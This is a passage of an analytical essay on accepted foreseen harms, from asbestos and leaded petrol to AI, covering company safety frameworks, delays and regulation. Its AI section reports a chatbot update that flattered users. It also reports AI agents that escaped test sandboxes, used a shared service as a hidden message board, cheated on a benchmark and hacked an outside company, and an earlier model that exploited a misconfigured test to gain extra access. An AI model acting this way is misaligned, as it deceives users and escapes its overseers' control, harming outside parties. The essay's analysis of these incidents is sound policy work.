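A lack of substitutes can also result from accepting the harm. Gee (2012) argues in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards* that the price of asbestos never included the cost of illness or of removing it from buildings, so other materials had to compete with an artificially cheap product. He cites an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have avoided about 34,000 of 56,000 expected deaths.

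Some substitutes also bring harms of their own. Bartley and Fairbrother (2025), in *Tackling toxins*, contrast the "progressive" substitution of ozone-depleting chemicals with "regrettable" substitution in the early regulation of PFOA's chemical family. GAO's *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* describes a similar worry that products labelled "BPA-free" may contain close chemical relatives of bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics. Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Regrettable for whom?*, point out that the word "regrettable" suggests an unfortunate accident. If a maker chooses a similar chemical because regulators know less about it, the word understates the maker's responsibility.

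### Visible victims

Visible deaths attract attention, but they did not by themselves decide whether a harm was accepted. New York banned leaded petrol after the Bayway deaths, and the British government appointed the Swann committee after babies died in Middlesbrough. But cars were accepted even though they killed thousands of people in full view every year. Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide before anyone had linked it to an injured baby, and biologists paused gene splicing when it had harmed no one.

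Victims seem to have more influence when they are customers or organised workers. In 1723 Massachusetts banned lead parts in rum stills after drinkers had fallen ill. Between 1909 and the 1930s, many European countries and Australia banned lead paint. Doctors already knew that lead paint poisoned children, but according to Needleman and Gee, the bans were meant to protect painters, though they eventually protected children too. The United States did not ban lead paint indoors until 1971.

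Shapira and Zingales conclude that concern for its reputation best deters a company from causing harm when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. Most of the accepted harms in the table were delayed, scattered or hard to trace to a cause. Car crashes were none of these, but the public had come to blame drivers and pedestrians instead of manufacturers.

### Concentrated benefits

The few companies that profit from a harmful product usually have more reason to lobby than the many people who each lose a little by it. Gee writes in *More or less precaution?* that societies have a limited capacity to prevent disasters, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose prevention.

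This explanation fits PFOA and leaded petrol well, but not cars or fossil fuels, which benefit most of the population. It also does not explain why CFCs, which had only a few large makers, were easier to control than carbon dioxide. A concentrated industry can fight regulation hard, but governments have fewer companies to negotiate with, and one of those companies may expect to profit from changing sides.

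The people harmed by a technology can be organised too. Le Menestrel and Rode describe how oyster farmers at Arcachon in France fought for restrictions on TBT, a poisonous paint that kept boats' hulls clean. French beekeepers fought for restrictions on an insecticide. In Newfoundland, inshore fishermen whose catches were falling commissioned a report on the state of the cod, which led officials to reassess the stock, but the fishery later collapsed. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are a minority. Most people harmed by pollution do not have a business that depends on stopping it.

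### Legal authority

The legal power to block a harmful product seems to have mattered, but those who had it did not always use it. No federal agency could ban leaded petrol in 1925, whereas by 1960 the FDA could keep thalidomide off the market if it was dissatisfied with the evidence. In 1977 the FDA also had the power to withdraw antibiotics from feed, but Congress told it to wait. The War Office could have refused the dangerous varnish, but at one point required it.

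Biologists, by contrast, stopped their experiments without a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers a good explanation. Research depends heavily on public money, and the scientists in a field often know one another, so funders and colleagues can enforce restraint. Parson's article also describes fears that particle accelerators at Brookhaven in New York and CERN near Geneva might destroy the Earth. Only two laboratories could run the experiments, and experts examined the danger during the years it took to build the machines. This kind of control is much harder once a product has millions of users.

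A legal duty to regulate can also discourage an agency that isn't ready to do so from concluding that a pollutant is dangerous. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA first decides whether emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. If it decides that they may, it must then propose regulations, according to Georgetown Law's *At Last, EPA Prepares to Regulate Lead in Aircraft Emissions*. The test does not require proof of harm, yet the EPA reached that conclusion about leaded aviation fuel only in 2023, after decades of petitions and half a century after it began to regulate lead in petrol for cars.

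### Rivalry

Competition makes it harder for one company to give up a harmful product alone. When 3M stopped making PFOA, DuPont kept using the chemical by making it itself.

But competition can also make companies ask for regulation. Needleman and Gee report that the potter Josiah Wedgwood (judging by the dates, the famous potter's son) was troubled by lead poisoning in his factories and by less scrupulous rivals. He asked the government to extend the Factories Act of 1833 to potteries so that they would all have the same costs. Other potters objected, and legal controls on lead came only in 1867. DuPont wanted an international treaty on CFCs for a similar reason, and Swedish farmers asked for a ban on growth promoters that would apply to them all.

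Intense rivalry does not always prevent action on a foreseen harm. Britain removed the poisonous varnish in the middle of a world war, while DuPont kept releasing PFOA without much pressure from competitors.

### Who pays for the research

Makers controlled most of the evidence on leaded petrol and PFOA for decades, and they may not have needed to falsify any of it. Le Menestrel and Rode explain that a company can bias the evidence by choosing which studies to fund, because people often judge a danger by counting the studies for and against it. Companies can also sponsor conferences and publish their papers without independent review, and other researchers will still cite them.

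Carbon dioxide is the clearest case that control of research cannot explain. Government and academic scientists studied it, Exxon's own scientists published sound forecasts, and emissions kept rising. Ford and Chrysler helped pay for crash research that Nader later used against the industry. Control of research also cannot explain why DuPont kept using PFOA, since DuPont had the evidence. It better explains why regulators and neighbours took so long to object.

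Independent researchers neglect hazards as well. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean reports on a search of 78 scientific journals from 2000 to 2009. Lead appeared in nearly 9,000 articles, about 35 for every one on PFOS, a close relative of PFOA. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA considered a priority for testing were mentioned only 352 times in total, and five of them were not mentioned at all. Grandjean thinks one reason is that scientists value repeating and confirming earlier work.

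Governments also spend far more on developing technologies than on studying their dangers. According to Gee's 2012 talk, the European Union spent about €70 billion on research into products between 2002 and 2013, and €465 million on research into protecting health and the environment from them.

### Doubt and the burden of proof

Officials who fail to act often say that the science was uncertain, but doubt cannot be the only obstacle. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, yet the United States took 51 years to start removing it from petrol. Governments agreed to limit the production of CFCs after 13 years, even though the idea that they destroy ozone was entirely new. Parson argues that new ways of causing harm are usually harder to regulate than known ones. This comparison is not a fair test of his whole argument, because he is writing mostly about the past few decades,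 when regulators had more power than in 1925.

Doubt also led to opposite decisions, keeping leaded petrol on sale and thalidomide off the market. The burden of proof differed, because critics had to show that the petrol was dangerous, whereas Merrell had to show that its drug was safe. In all six accepted cases the burden lay mainly on the critics. But the burden of proof does not fully explain the decisions either, because British critics of the aircraft varnish also had to make their case, and the Swann committee restricted antibiotics before anyone had conclusive proof.

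The right amount of proof depends on the consequences of being wrong. Gee quotes the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1965 that fairly slight evidence would justify withdrawing a drug for pregnant women. Hill wanted fair evidence before employers replaced a useful oil that probably caused cancer, and very strong evidence before the government restricted people's smoking, fuel or diet. Under the decision rule, with *s* equal to 1, this means setting a lower threshold for *p* when *H* is large compared with *B*.

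Some apparent doubt comes from the way scientists write. Grandjean complains that people describe a study as "negative" when it finds no statistically significant effect, and then treat it as evidence of safety, even though the study may have been too small to detect an effect. At other times companies encourage the doubt. By the late 1990s it was clear that the American limit on beryllium in workplace air did not protect workers. Brush Wellman, a beryllium producer, organised a conference that promoted the need for more research before any new limit.

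The European Environment Agency's first collection, which Grandjean quotes, concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter "even more" than a lack of trusted information. Most of the accepted cases here fit that conclusion, but "political will" is a vague explanation. People tend to infer that it was missing from the fact that nobody acted, so its absence cannot also explain why nobody acted.

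### People who ignore their own losses

People sometimes ignore warnings even when they would bear much of the harm themselves. Penn Today's *How firms can overcome the 'paradox of preparedness'* describes a report that two New Zealand companies wrote during the Ebola outbreak of 2013–16 to warn businesses and the government about weak links in the supply chain if another pandemic came. Neither the businesses nor the government acted, and by the time companies looked at the report again after the Covid-19 outbreak in China, it was too late. The decision rule cannot easily explain this unless managers thought a pandemic was extremely unlikely.

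People may accept a foreseen harm for several psychological reasons. Le Menestrel and Rode cite evidence that people usually neglect rare events they have not experienced, then may exaggerate the danger just after one happens. Worry about one problem can also reduce concern about another, so a manager with a budget crisis may worry little about a pandemic. In the "pensioners' party fallacy", people who work with a slow poison can feel reassured when they see healthy retired colleagues at the firm's parties, because they forget those who have died.

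People also tend to believe what suits them. One of Manville's presidents later said that the company's fatal blunder was denial, and that managers at every level were unable or unwilling to believe in the long-term effects of asbestos. Such people may put the probability of harm at 1 per cent when an outsider with the same evidence would put it at 50 per cent.

Manville acted differently in 1986, when it learned that its fibreglass might cause cancer. It labelled the product as a possible carcinogen despite its lawyers' reluctance. Nearly five years later, further analysis suggested that the excess of cancers among workers was too small to justify the label. Le Menestrel and Rode still count the policy as a commercial success.

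Their general account is hard to test, however. They found that continuing looked profitable in virtually every case they reviewed, but nearly every product looks profitable to its maker, including products that companies withdraw. Most of their cases come from collections of ignored warnings, so the cases cannot show whether less profit was at stake when companies heeded warnings. Self-deception is also hard to test, because after a disaster people can call almost any mistaken belief denial.

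### Whether acceptance was reasonable at the time

Many of the decisions look better when judged only on what people knew at the time. In 1953 most British experts thought that resistance would stay on the farm. In 1983 forecasts of ozone loss had just fallen sharply, and the scientists who advised the American government on carbon dioxide did not recommend cutting emissions. Parson argues that industrial democracies have controlled most technological risks well. Le Menestrel and Rode, who are much more critical of business, warn that blaming companies in hindsight can overlook the mixed pressures they faced.

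The objection is sound for some decisions, but weaker for what followed them. Waiting is often reasonable when an early mistake would be expensive and better evidence is coming, but only if somebody collects that evidence and is prepared to act on it. The American government did not collect it for leaded petrol, and neither did the British government for antibiotics in animal feed. Scientists did, however, measure the ozone layer after 1974, and governments responded. The objection is weakest for PFOA, because DuPont had set strict exposure limits for its own workers before the 1984 meeting, yet the record of that meeting contains no discussion of a safe limit for people living nearby.

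Le Menestrel and Rode suggest a remedy called assurance bonding, in which a company deposits enough money to cover the possible damage before it starts. This would raise *s* towards 1, and bankruptcy would no longer limit what victims could recover. The solvent company would then refuse to sell on a 10 per cent chance of harm, and would pay up to £18 million for the study that could settle the question. But a regulator would have to estimate *H* before the product went on sale, when people usually know least about it. The regulator might therefore set a bond too small to change anything, or so large that it kept harmless products off the market.

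## What AI developers and governments have done with warnings

In most of the older cases, the warnings came from outsiders or from staff who could not act on them. With AI, some of the starkest warnings come from the chief executives of the companies that build it. Most of these warnings are about disasters that have not happened, so nobody can yet say whether they are right. But AI has also caused smaller harms that somebody had warned about. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and in July 2026 the company's software agents broke into another company's computers.

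The four-part test for knowing acceptance gives mixed results:

| Condition | Flattering chatbot | Break-in | Future catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated before the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right cause and size | Cause only | Cause, but not size | Nobody can know yet |
| Reached those who decide | Only a vague version | In part | Yes |
| They went ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some delays |

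### The flattering chatbot

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. Developers refine such a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For an update that April, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery.

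OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking of its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive agreeableness in a chatbot) "for a while", but no test before release measured it. The managers gave the user data more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

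The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated chatbot flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The testers' description, "slightly off", was too vague to count as foreseeing the harm. A much clearer warning had appeared in October 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, showed that people who rate chatbots' answers sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on such ratings can encourage flattery. OpenAI's own published rules also discouraged sycophancy. The company knew the general cause but had not built a test for sycophancy, so the case looks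 more like neglect than a deliberate choice to accept the harm.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It promised to block future releases if testers judged that they behaved badly, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. The promise moved some of the burden of proof onto whoever wants to launch.

It is hard to say how much damage the update did in the few days it was live. OpenAI now faces many lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in delusions, suicides and violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a group of them, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. But most of the suits concern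 the chatbot in general, not the update, and the courts have not yet decided whether the chatbot caused the harm. Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old whose suicide led to the best-known case, died about two weeks before the update.

When OpenAI replaced the agreeable GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

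### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from one another and from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how AI agents got out of their sandboxes. The sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents found that they could use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with two researchers from the evaluation group METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning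 and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board.

The agents were trying to pass their test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

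### Which warnings fit the break-in

OpenAI has warned about AI and cyberattacks since at least 2018, when some of its staff co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI. That report was mainly about people using AI to attack others, and it did not predict the cause of the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had told the agents to attack.

A closer warning appeared in the safety report OpenAI published with its o1 model in September 2024. During a hacking test, the computer o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, which made the task impossible. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to restart the target with a command that revealed the answer. OpenAI called this harmless, but also an example of a model gaining extra access in pursuit of its goal. The July 2026 incident also involved impossible tasks, persistent models and a weak test environment. But o1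 never left OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not predict in the report that a model would attack an outside company.

OpenAI's staff saw more specific signs in the weeks before the break-in:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the message board. They decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
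- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed.
- By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board. If so, part of the warning never reached them, much as Dan Applegate's memo about the DC-10 never got past Convair. But the staff on duty in June could have stopped the evaluation. They knew that agents were communicating outside their sandboxes, though they did not foresee that outsiders would suffer.

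OpenAI also chose to run the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a reasonable aim, but the weaker safeguards made secure sandboxes and close monitoring more important.

### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

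This would count as knowing acceptance only if OpenAI noticed the signs and ignored them. Its internal messages may show whether it did, but Bonta complains that the company has refused to hand over most of what he asked for. Bonta says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says its own monitoring led it to the connection on 20 July. Either way, OpenAI found out after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down, as KQED reported.

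OpenAI's spokesman replied that California's suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during tests, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across the major companies. But the reply does little to show that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem, because a common problem is easier to foresee.

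Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. If it counted each customer OpenAI misled, the total could be far higher.

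Before the suit, OpenAI had locked away the model mainly responsible, postponed some training and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It has since released Astra.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

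In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leaders of the main American laboratories have also described the danger separately:

| Who | When | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
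| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | A 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No figure, but "non-zero" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | A 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" |

These figures are personal guesses, and they do not all describe the same event. Musk was talking about the end of humanity, whereas things could go very badly in Amodei's sense without killing everyone. As with Healy's nuclear power station, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome alone whether the odds were right. But the statements show that the people making the decisions have heard the warning and are knowingly accepting a risk they consider serious, even though nobody can say whether they have foreseen a harm.

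Amodei has since objected to such figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he wrote that imagining AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster is "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Amodei is right that the chance depends on what people do, but he could give one figure for the industry's present course and another for the slower course he recommends. Without the first figure, readers cannot tell how likely he thinks the right choices are. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

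### Why they build it anyway

The first reason these leaders give is that somebody else would build AI if they didn't. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

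The second reason is AI's potential benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so a delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. But 1 per cent of the world's population is about 82 million people. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

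Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field can make the others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

This argument holds only if a careful newcomer lowers the risk by joining in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the newcomer's example reduces the chance to 17 per cent, it was right to join, although it is still helping to build something very dangerous. If it mainly speeds up the race and raises the chance to 22 per cent, it should have stayed out.

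There is some evidence for both effects. Anthropic published its first safety framework (rules on which model abilities trigger which precautions) in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. But Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can also make the same argument. Altman and Musk used it against Google, Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. There are now four large competitors, when there might have been only one or two.

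Musk has also given a less public-spirited reason. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about what to do. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. American companies' lead over Chinese ones is much shorter than that, so he thinks safety probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Much of the dispute is about how long the safety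 research will take and whether China would agree to wait.

### Precautions that depend on rivals

All three of these safety frameworks have at some point allowed for weaker precautions if competitors are careless. OpenAI's version of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and ensure it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's version of February 2025 says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them.

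Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

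The reasoning is fairly good for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get an equally capable model with no safeguards, they will use that one, and a second company's safeguards will protect few people. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. Suppose two companies each run an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.75 per cent, and either company could almost halve it by becoming perfectly safe, even if the other changed nothing.

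In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow them all down. Josiah Wedgwood wanted the Factories Act extended to all potteries for much the same reason.

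### Releases that companies delayed or narrowed

Companies have also held back models because of warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and many researchers regard the episode as a false alarm, though the nine-month delay did little harm.

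In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, although it had not shown that the model would. The burden of proof was therefore on the maker, as it was for thalidomide in the United States, but Anthropic had imposed this burden on itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software first.

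The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). That is a real sacrifice, but the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so the new one is still far more capable of attacks. Moonshot also published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) in November, so other people can train it further and may be able to restore the lost hacking ability.

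### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

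This is good evidence that a warning can change a decision before any harm occurs. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it does not measure any security benefit Anthropic may gain.

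Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. AI already does much of this research, and Amodei worries that models will improve their successors faster than people can check them. He wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

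In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is now offering to slow to 85.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that markets will punish any company that slows down.

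### What governments can enforce

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He objected that it regulated models by size, whether or not they were used for risky purposes. A year later he signed a narrower law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Under that law, developers must report losing control of a model only if this kills or injures someone, and the break-in at Hugging Face did neither. This may be why Bonta relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

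The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

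The US federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Amodei says the White House has since encouraged companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic has begun to do, and has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

American competition law may make it harder for companies to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and the other three companies, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press described the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement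 on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey, *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace for every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree on a pace among themselves.

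## Whether the historical record carries over to AI

People who forecast AI's dangers usually hope that better forecasts will lead to better decisions. The older cases suggest that they may be disappointed. The argument runs like this:

1. In the past, accurate warnings rarely changed decisions on their own.
2. Decisions about AI share the features that made those warnings ineffective.
3. Better forecasts of AI's dangers will therefore rarely change decisions on their own.

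A forecast can be necessary to prevent harm even if it isn't enough on its own. If Molina and Rowland had not explained how CFCs could destroy ozone, the scientists who found the ozone hole in 1985 would have known much less about its cause, and governments could hardly have agreed on a treaty two years later.

### Whether accuracy was ever enough

"Rarely" is too strong for the first premise. The six accepted harms are a selected sample, so they cannot show how often accurate warnings fail. They do show that an accurate warning can reach the right people and still fail, and in several cases the documents show why. This supports the weaker premise that accuracy is often not enough when the people who decide gain by going ahead and others bear most of the harm. It leads to the weaker conclusion that nobody should count on better forecasts of AI's dangers to change decisions on their own.

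Some warnings that people heeded were not accurate forecasts. Frances Kelsey did not foresee what thalidomide would do, and the biologists who paused gene splicing feared something that has never happened. Kelsey could hold back the drug because the law let her wait for evidence, and the biologists could pause their work because they controlled the experiments.

CFC spray cans are a better counterexample. American companies and regulators phased them out because of a forecast, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. But other propellants were cheaper, so acting on the forecast cost little.

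The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a counterexample from AI in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). He argues that programs that help make decisions about people have discriminated less than readers of the research might have feared, because researchers showed early on that careless use would produce biased results. But a small amount of harm would also be consistent with the researchers having exaggerated the risk, and the year 2000 problem presents the same difficulty.

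Some direct evidence supports Lazar's explanation. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong about up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The companies whose programs they tested released much more accurate versions within about a year. However, Buolamwini and Gebru were measuring products already on sale, the companies could check the result themselves, and the repair was fairly cheap. A forecast of catastrophe has few of these advantages.

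### How far AI resembles the older cases

| Feature | Most of the accepted harms | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Quick, and large for the makers | Quick, and very large for the makers |
| People harmed | Mostly people other than the deciders | Other people in smaller accidents, possibly everyone in the worst case |
| Timing | Often decades later | Possibly within a few years |
| Tracing the harm to its cause | Usually hard | Fairly easy for a break-in, hard for effects on jobs or politics |
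| Burden of proof | On critics | Mostly on critics, apart from companies' own rules |
| Substitute | Often available at some cost | None that people agree on |

The second premise holds up well for gains and the burden of proof. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", so they still largely judge their own safety.

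AI differs from the earlier technologies in timing. A developer who expects an AI disaster soon cannot use discounting to dismiss it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, damage in five years counts for 78 per cent of its full value, while damage in 51 years, the delay before the United States began removing lead from petrol, counts for only 8 per cent.

Some writers think AI is broadly comparable to older technologies and find this reassuring. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that familiar tools such as safety standards, inspections and liability can deal with most of AI's risks. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that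 a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier technologies.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, the history of such technologies is not very comforting. Farming let populations grow, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. In 1841, life expectancy at birth was about 26 years in industrial Liverpool and 41 in England and Wales as a whole. Industry eventually made nearly everyone richer and healthier, but many people who lived through the change did not benefit. Early suffering isn't inevitable, since vaccines and clean water helped people almost at once. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are also far too few cases to estimate how likely AI is to follow the same pattern.

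### Reasons to expect warnings about AI to work better

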